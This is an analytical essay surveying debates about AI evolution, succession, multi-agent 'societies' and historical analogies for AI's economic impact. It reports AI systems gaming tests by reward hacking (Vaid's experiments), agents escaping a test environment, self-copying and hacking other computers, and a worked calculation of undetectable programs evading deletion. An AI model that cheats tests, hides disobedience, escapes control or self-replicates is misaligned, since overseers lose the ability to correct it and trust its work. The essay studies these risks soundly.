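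AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers use some far more than others. Hendrycks denies that inheritance requires reproduction, so his argument doesn't depend on whether copies of a model count as offspring. He also expects AI to evolve through perhaps millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

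He then argues that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, and a competitor tells its agents not to get caught. The competitor's agents have more options, so they will sometimes make more money. Companies with stricter rules then have to relax them or lose business. Meanwhile, people stop checking the agents' work because months go by without a mistake. In this scenario, AI ends up with most of the control without anyone deciding to hand it over.

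*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and concludes that AI will be "more fit than humans". But being better at spreading doesn't necessarily lead to replacement. Chickens outnumber people several times over, but they aren't replacing us. For one group to replace another, both must need the same scarce resources. Grey squirrels displaced red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom without merging with them, and AI might similarly compete with people for energy, land and money.

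*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from a string of verbal arguments. It asked for a mathematical model, like the many that biologists and economists have for competition.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which each AI lineage inherits some probability of acting on its own account instead of as people want. Copies act independently but face the same shocks, so a lineage can benefit from hedging. For example, suppose people are lax in half of all years and strict in the other half. Disobedient copies triple in number in a lax year, and people delete them all in a strict year, while the number of obedient copies stays the same.

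A lineage that always disobeys disappears in the first strict year, and one that always obeys never grows. If each copy has a one-in-four chance of disobeying, the lineage grows by 50% in a lax year and shrinks by 25% in a strict one, so it is 12.5% larger after one of each. In these conditions, selection favours AI that behaves well most of the time, which is less frightening than purely selfish AI but harder to detect.

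The model makes its assumptions explicit but doesn't show that they are true. The paper acknowledges that the amount of shared risk is hard to estimate, and that in reality selection may depend on the organisations that develop and deploy AI. Boudry and Friederich focus on those organisations in their reply to Hendrycks.

### Tame or feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and lack of aggression, and often killed the ones that attacked people. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfishness, but breeding produces the traits breeders want. Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts the results of blind selection.

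This is the most serious flaw in Hendrycks's argument as he stated it. The two philosophers think AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight and armies may want aggressive AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went feral, that is, if it copied itself and competed for resources without human control.

Hendrycks could reply that breeders in a competitive market don't always get what they want. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, risky technologies that companies have also developed under competition. But an AI agent's failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash. A customer may never find out that the agent broke the law or concealed a mistake. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful as traits that could spread.

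The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, sides with Hendrycks. In April 2026 he, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels published a warning in PNAS about evolvable AI, meaning AI that undergoes Darwinian evolution. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, their paper uses the phrase "Life 2.0". In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry says that without action there may be a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Calling this a major transition stretches his own term, because one population can displace another without independent units becoming parts of a whole.

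The three researchers distinguish breeding, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an open ecosystem, in which nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry recognises these as his own categories of domesticated and feral. He and the researchers disagree about how easily one turns into the other.

Müller and his co-authors give two reasons to expect that breeding AI will go worse than breeding dogs. The first is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which helps it escape control, whereas breeders selected animals for traits such as wool or milk, which don't. The second is that if AI systems can copy themselves, imperfect control selects for the systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

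A simple calculation shows how fast that could happen. Suppose a million self-copying programs are running on a network and one of them can't be detected. In every round, the operators delete 90% of the programs they can detect, and then the remaining programs double. After six rounds there are 64 undetectable programs and 64 detectable ones. After ten rounds there are about a thousand undetectable programs and probably no detectable ones.

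But this calculation begins with programs that copy themselves, and Boudry denied in a commentary that AI was close to doing this. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had broken into other computers to do so. They agreed that evolution hadn't caused this behaviour, but argued that the behaviour makes an open ecosystem possible. They also warned that testing complex AI by its behaviour, as developers do, could miss rare but catastrophic failures.

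In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that animal breeders also judged by appearances for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genetics. He thinks apparent deception by language models serves no interest of theirs, because their survival doesn't depend on fooling anyone. A moth's misleading wing pattern, by contrast, spreads because it helps moths survive.

Boudry is right that a goal in a computer program need not come with an instinct for survival. His argument about deception is weaker, because training can reward a model for fooling its graders. Harm also does not depend on motive, as he recognises when he writes that a virus may not "want" to kill you. A reader of his essay pointed to an incident in which an agent system using OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that account is right, AI can cause this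 kind of harm without generations of selection for selfishness.

Both sides want to restrict AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, and Müller and his colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. They disagree about how far to go beyond that. Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, that uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying action against it. Boudry objects that this principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology, and gives the example of countries that avoided nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel instead.

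### Would replacement be a good thing?

Whether AI will replace us is a separate question from whether it should. Butler, Hendrycks and Szathmáry thought it could happen and urged people to prevent it, while Moravec expected it and was content. Evolutionary success can't settle the disagreement, because selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it would be a worthy successor. The rabies virus, for example, spreads very well by manipulating the animals it infects.

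The AI researcher Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, defended succession in a September 2025 podcast interview. He argued that no authority speaks for the whole world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that either AI or people enhanced by AI will inevitably succeed us. His conclusion covers both merging and replacement, which would be very different for the people involved.

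Sutton also thought people could choose whether to see such machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. His four premises are about what will happen, and none of them gives a reason to be proud. If calling AI our offspring is a choice, it isn't evidence that we should be pleased to let AI replace us.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a more demanding standard, that of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to determine the future of life instead of humanity. On this view, most possible replacements would be disasters, including any that felt nothing and valued nothing. Anyone who accepts this standard has a reason to delay building machines that could replace us until we can test whether they meet it. Even a very valuable being might not be entitled to take anyone's place.

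Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, suggested in October 2025 that the idea of AI succeeding humans appeals to people partly because it relieves a painful conflict. Someone who builds AI and also fears it may find comfort in thinking that being replaced is noble or inevitable. This may explain why the belief spreads, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, and fear of replacement could have psychological causes too.

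Much of the persuasion comes from words such as "species," which suggests a population that reproduces within its own line and competes with ours as a group. But AI developers borrow from one another's systems all the time, and a company can retire a whole model in a day. *Instrumental succession* stresses that natural selection shaped human goals around reproduction, while engineers made AI, so we can't assume that AI will behave as a rival species would.

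"Successor" suggests a vacant position that somebody has to fill, as when a king dies, but humanity doesn't hold such a position. People could also hand over more and more decisions to AI without any machine wanting to succeed them, and there might then never be a moment when anyone agreed to the change.

Calling AI our "child" assumes the most. Parents usually love their children, bring them up, and hope to be outlived by them. Those feelings are appropriate partly because parents will die anyway and their children will carry on human life. An AI that took over from humanity would replace our actual children too.

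## Will greater intelligence be one mind or a society?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect intelligence to grow like a city, as billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) cooperate, compete and argue. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), they call it "almost certainly wrong" to imagine the singularity as one mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. They also reject the picture of AI as a single party facing humanity, which is how people who call it a successor or a rival species see it.

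Their case starts from history, which they read as a series of social intelligence explosions:

1. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent. The size of the group mattered more than the difficulty of the habitat.
2. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, so nobody had to work everything out again. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the cultural ratchet.
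3. Writing, law and bureaucracy put knowledge into institutions that could do more than any of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without grasping what they did for the economy.
4. Companies now train language models on what people have written, which moves this social intelligence into machines.

Evans and his co-authors say that none of the earlier explosions was an upgrade to individual brains, but this is wrong about the primates. The social brain hypothesis, which they rely on, holds that primates' brains improved because life in groups favoured individuals with better ones. Language and writing fit their claim better, since people's brains have changed little since the first cities.

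Human intelligence could grow quickly only through groups, because people had no way to redesign their brains. Engineers can redesign a machine, so although human history shows that social growth is powerful, it doesn't show that growth in a single mind is impossible.

### Arguments inside one model

The main new evidence for the social view comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that working often reads like a conversation, with remarks such as "Wait, that's not a word."

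The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. They then used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the questions with answers, shifts of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations in the models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions than DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

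Kim and colleagues also had Gemini estimate how many perspectives each piece of working contained. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, a detailed commentary, gives the averages as about 2.9 for reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. To test Gemini's judgements, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four. So Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but the test doesn't show that it can recognise a text with only one speaker.

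Counting alone can't show that conversation helps, so the researchers also intervened in three ways:

- **Changing the model's internal activity.** In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.
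- **Rewarding only results.** They trained another small model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself more often, although nobody had rewarded it for that.
- **Starting from dialogue or monologue.** They first showed some copies of this model worked solutions in the form of a dialogue, and others solutions to the same problems in a single voice. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue group solved 38% of the puzzles and the monologue group 28%.

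The experiments are good evidence that dialogue helps small models learn to reason, but it is less clear whether dialogue is necessary. In the model that learned from rewards alone, shifts of perspective became rarer again after about 160 of the 250 training steps, as it found answers more directly. The monologue group also nearly caught up by the end, though in a second family of models it stayed far behind. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its work more often, so some of the gain may have come from checking rather than from anything social.

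Evans and his co-authors write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. That claim is too strong. According to *A Closer Look*, the statistical analysis behind it attributes about 20% of the advantage to social behaviour, and such an analysis can't prove causation.

Kim and colleagues do not take a position on whether the voices form a society. The commentary lists three explanations that fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain turns of phrase are useful, it may contain something like separate reasoners that exchange ideas, or it may be combining several hypotheses in a way that only looks like conversation.

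The voices in a model's reasoning don't seem to form a society in any strong sense. They all come from one network trained for one reward and stop when it gives its answer, whereas members of a society have their own memories and interests and can leave or outlive one another. Similarly, a playwright who writes a quarrel between five characters is still one person, even if writing it helps the playwright think.

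Societies need courts and contracts mainly because their members want different things. The voices in a model's reasoning don't have conflicting goals, so we can learn little from them about how to govern billions of agents. If anything, the study supports the view that greater intelligence will be one mind, since a company that can get the benefits of debate inside one model has less need to build a society around it.

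### Turchin and the global brain

The idea that the singularity will be both a social event and an evolutionary transition is several decades old. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) that the major steps in evolution are "metasystem transitions". Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin wrote with Cliff Joslyn, defines such a transition as one in which copies of a system, perhaps with variations, join into a larger system with a new mechanism that controls them. The classic example is cells joining into a body. Turchin also described a hierarchy of controls, in which movement is the control of position, a simple reflex is the control of movement, and so on up to culture, which is the control of human thinking.

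Turchin's definition depends on control, while the biologists' depends on reproduction, and his covers far more cases. Conscripts who form an army go through a metasystem transition, even though they can still have children on their own. Computing went through one when programmers began to write in Fortran, because a translating program now controlled the programs that controlled the machine. Since the definition includes both Fortran and the first animals, we can't use it to judge how momentous the next case will be.

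Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher who worked with Turchin and Joslyn, connected this theory to the singularity. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he describes the internet as the beginning of a "global brain". People coordinate through it without planning to, because each person leaves traces that others use. Wikipedia's editors, for example, rarely meet but improve each other's work. Better shared tools spread inventions faster, and some of those inventions improve the tools.

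Heylighen thought this loop produced hyperbolic growth. Population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, when families got smaller, but he suggested that the hyperbolic growth had continued in "human potential", meaning health, education, wealth and the ability to innovate. He projected a singularity around 2040 and interpreted it as a metasystem transition, in which humanity and its technology would become a superorganism.

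This preserves the curve by replacing a count of people with something that Heylighen admits is difficult to quantify. The curve also does not establish that a superorganism will form. Innovation could speed up enormously while people stayed as separate as they are now, so growth and integration need separate evidence.

The theory also contains a tension, because Turchin's definition requires a mechanism that controls this network, but according to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review, no individual, organisation or machine does. Heylighen could answer that the shared medium controls it, as the order of search results steers people without commands. But a company decides how to rank those results and could change the ranking.

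Later versions moved closer to the *Science* article. In *Return to Eden?* (2013), Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to be spread across all people and machines rather than contained in one AI system. He thought it would solve practically all our problems within a few decades, but warned that before then failures could cascade through a closely connected network. *A World of Views* (2014) went further and redefined the singularity as the whole expansion of intelligence since civilisation began.

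Evans and his co-authors similarly say that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in reasoning models and in people who work with AI. In August 2026 Axios reported that leading AI developers also saw a turning point. It called this the possible start of an "intelligence explosion", but used the phrase to mean machines accelerating their own development. People use the phrase for both five thousand years of civilisation and the next five years of AI research, so their agreement that an intelligence explosion is happening means very little.

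### Would a society of agents be slower or safer?

Evans and colleagues cite the theory of major transitions from biology, but their history fits only that theory's idea about inheritance, because none of the steps they describe produced a new evolutionary individual.

Groups of AI agents might come closer in one respect. The article describes an agent that faces a hard problem, makes copies of itself, gives them subtasks and combines the results. The copies share a goal, so they have little reason for conflict. But the group dissolves once it has solved the problem, much as slime moulds gather only in hard times, and it leaves no offspring groups for natural selection to act on.

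The biological comparison also conflicts with what the three researchers want. In a completed transition, the parts, such as the cells of a brain, have almost no conflict and no independent life. Evans and his co-authors want people and machines to keep disagreeing, restraining each other and holding each other to account, so the society they recommend would have to stop short of a transition.

A society of AI agents could still grow explosively. Humanity took about two centuries to grow from one billion people to eight, whereas a company can run eight times as many agents as soon as it has enough machines. If the agents improve the software so that the same machines can run more agents, the result is Good's loop with a population in place of a single machine. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, not on whether the researchers count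 as one mind or ten thousand.

A society can also be dangerous. Empires whose members all had ordinary human intelligence have destroyed smaller societies. Evans and his co-authors worry that fear of a single supermind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Some policies might deserve that criticism, but limits on training or automated research would also restrain a fast-growing population of agents.

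### Rules for agents

The article's policy conclusion is that building institutions for agents deserves as much effort as building the agents. Companies now correct models mostly through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Evans and his co-authors compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They prefer "institutional alignment", in which roles and rules constrain behaviour whoever fills the roles, as in a courtroom. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for discrimination, and an AI in the judicial branch might check an executive agency's risk assessments.

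A company trains a model once and every copy then has the correction, so the comparison with parents is misleading. A billion agents might run on a dozen models. But an auditor that runs on the same model as the system it audits may have the same blind spots. For both correction and oversight, the number of different models may matter more than the number of agents.

The article mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of a machine society. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook and found "scalability without socialization". The agents interacted a lot but hardly adapted to feedback or to one another, and none gained lasting influence. Moltbook is therefore a weak start for a machine society, because a cultural ratchet needs lasting influence.

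### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share their work influence each other, sometimes for the worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. For example, a test for an adding program might expect 2 + 2 to be 5. An honest agent would fail that test or report it, while a cheating agent would write code that returns 5 for that one sum.

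Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. The table shows results for one OpenAI model. They come from several experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always as rejected | 34% |
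| An unmarked cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The agents were probably influenced both by the word "accepted", which worked like permission, and by the teammate's code, which showed how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. Permission had an effect even without an example. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that code which passed the tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to look at.

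In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

However, the habit didn't last long. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Agents that continued in the same conversation often cheated again, but fresh agents that had only a predecessor's notes cheated little more than usual. This fits the findings from Moltbook that agents can copy each other quickly without passing much on. That could change if a company trained its next model on accepted work that included cheats.

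These results partly support Evans and his co-authors, because tests of a model working alone would have missed most of the cheating. But the automated check was itself a simple institution, and it turned one violation into many. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before it is accepted.

Training the individual model still mattered. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Relying on this would be unwise, because another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

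### When safety is nobody's job

A group can also do harm even when no member cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms.

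A single agent usually leaned towards saving patients, while teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, leaned more towards saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

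The researchers attribute the teams' worse results to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in crowds where each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. Across five models, single agents caught an average of 24 points more cases than teams. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points.

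The AI that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less on the news task.

Evans and his co-authors admire institutions that hold more knowledge than their scribes do. The programmers in these teams worked much like those scribes. Each wrote one part of the program as instructed, and often nobody checked what the whole program would do to patients.

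The preferred remedy, having power check power, had mixed results. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The best results came from combining a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole and could change any file, which is closer to central command than to a separation of powers.

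But in other tasks, where teams wrote consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the team. This role is much more like the independent auditor that the *Science* article recommends. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks, teams with this lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

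## Is AI more like the industrial revolution, electricity or print?

People who want to apply old institutions, such as auditors and separate branches of government, to AI assume that it resembles earlier technologies. Writers who share this assumption mostly compare AI with the industrial revolution, electricity or the printing press. They choose the industrial revolution to show how large the change could be, and electricity to argue that the change will take decades. Those who choose print see AI as a new way of sharing what people know rather than a new kind of mind.

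### A change as large as industry

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, built the industrial revolution into a definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

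- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- It can do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker.
- It becomes so advanced in an area such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that it drives such a change itself.

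Karnofsky pointed out that people used their intelligence to produce the new technologies and ideas that drove both earlier revolutions. After two such changes in about 10,000 years, a third would not be unprecedented. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10% or more.

The analogy with the industrial revolution shows that change on this scale is possible but leaves open whether AI will cause it. Saying that transformative AI will matter as much as the steam engine only repeats the definition. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because others use "transformative" for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions consultants' forecasts for business and comparisons with electricity, and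 says that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, whereas the paper estimated that AI research effort was growing around 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI would go from doing 1% as much research as people to doing as much as all of them in about 17 months. Governments would not speed up to match. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, they would have had about 31 hours to handle the Cuban missile crisis instead of thirteen days.

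The industrial revolution gives no support for such speed. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the trades that used steam were a small part of the economy, and owners had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse could still be right about discoveries if most of them then went unused for decades, as many of the mathematical results of 2026 may.

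Most British workers also waited a long time for the benefits. Robert Allen, another economic historian, found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and very profitable, so owners took most of the early gains and reinvested their profits until there was enough machinery for wages to rise with output. Historians disagree about the size of the gap because they measure prices differently.

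One reason wages could catch up, which the comparison with industry leaves out, is that industrial machines replaced muscle and left people in charge of the thinking, so more mills needed more mechanics, clerks and designers. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what people will do when machines take over from brain power, since people turned to brain power last time. For anyone who expects that to happen, horses are a closer precedent than weavers, because horses had only muscle to offer and farmers stopped keeping them once tractors were cheap enough.

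### Why factories waited forty years for electricity

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on productivity. Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by pointing to how slowly factories had adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to supply half.

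In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with a motor, or by giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They saved some fuel but kept the old layout. The large gains came when every machine had its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's paper, explains that owners could then remove the heavy shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many had good reason to wait, because their old buildings and engines still worked. David attributed about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

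Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its effects on the economy to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument depends on separating stages that forecasters often treat as one. The AI examples and obstacles in the table come from Narayanan's World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

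| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Generating and transmitting current | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | Motors and lamps | A code editor with AI | A product has to be reliable, which is harder than passing a test |
| Early adoption | A motor in place of the steam engine | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
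| Adaptation | The rebuilt factory | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

Faster invention does little to shorten the total time if the later stages take longest. Suppose a new medical AI takes one year to invent, two to turn into a product, three for hospitals to test and nine for them to reorganise around it. If the inventors finished in a day, patients would wait about fourteen years instead of fifteen.

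Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mainly from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals would behave or fare, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious product, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

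Even where AI works well, faster work can create more work elsewhere. The economist Brad DeLong, who applies David's account to AI in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, points out that if everybody writes three times as fast, everybody has three times as much to read. If you spend your day writing and reading, you save time only if writing used to take more than three quarters of it. Someone who wrote for 80% of the day saves about 13% of it. Someone who wrote for half the day now has a day and two thirds of work.

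Narayanan and Kapoor also have an answer to the worry about brain power. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, much as people now control machines that do far more physical work than humanity could. But people were needed to control engines because that was mental work, which engines couldn't do. Controlling AI is also mental work, so a company that trusts one AI system to check another may not need a person to do it. The precedent therefore supports their expectation only as long as people remain better than AI at supervision or the law requires people to do it.

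Electricity also differs from AI in what it does for research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, distinguish general-purpose technologies from inventions that improve the process of invention, such as the compound microscope. They find that generative AI, which produces text and images, has the characteristics of both. They still expect it to take a long time to integrate into the economy. However, AI can help with the reorganisation that its own spread requires, for example by advising a factory owner on where to put the machines, which electricity could not do.

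### The case that AI is abnormal

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disagrees mainly because it expects a research feedback loop to begin within two to ten years and make obsolete any calculation about what AI can't do. It also disputes the electricity comparison separately from this forecast.

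Hospitals that buy prediction tools are among the world's most cautious customers, but the group thinks the boldest adopters will set the pace. Many doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals, and one study found that 76% used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People also sometimes keep using a product after it fails badly. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and millions of people resumed using it after a brief shutdown.

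The group adds that three adopters matter far more than the rest: AI companies, governments and armed forces. A dentist who still keeps paper records in 2035 would not stop an AI company from automating its own research. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that nothing drastic can happen because hospitals are slow to adopt AI, but it is less effective against the claim that most of the economy will change slowly. The group acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industries that need robots and refitted factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

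The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety limits the speed of learning whenever errors could cause serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took so long only because AI needs far more data than people do, which could change.

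Both arguments omit the distinction between learning to drive and proving that the software drives safely. The United States has very roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% sure that its death rate was no higher, however quickly the software had learned. Better simulations might reduce that distance, but regulators would first need proof that the simulations were reliable.

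In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other, but they did object to the adoption figures. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that is little evidence of how many use it, for how long and for what. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is so far from 76% that the surveys must have used different questions or sampled different kinds of doctor.

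They reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after these came out, but that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select the right model automatically. Low use had therefore come partly from a badly designed menu, and not only from people being slow to learn. OpenAI could fix the menu in one release, whereas factory owners in 1900 had no similarly quick way to make electricity easier to adopt.

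### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 both teams signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do on a computer, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the effects of such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

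The remaining dispute is mostly about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The agreement extends to policy. Both teams want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that can follow the technology closely. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems on its own, and they think rapid self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic. A government can act on these points without settling which comparison is right.

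Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their claim more conditional. In April 2025 they wrote that their argument that AI's impacts will be slow would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that self-improving AI might cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which meets Karnofsky's first definition. People who call AI normal and people who call it transformative can therefore agree about how large its effects will eventually be and disagree only about how quickly they will arrive.

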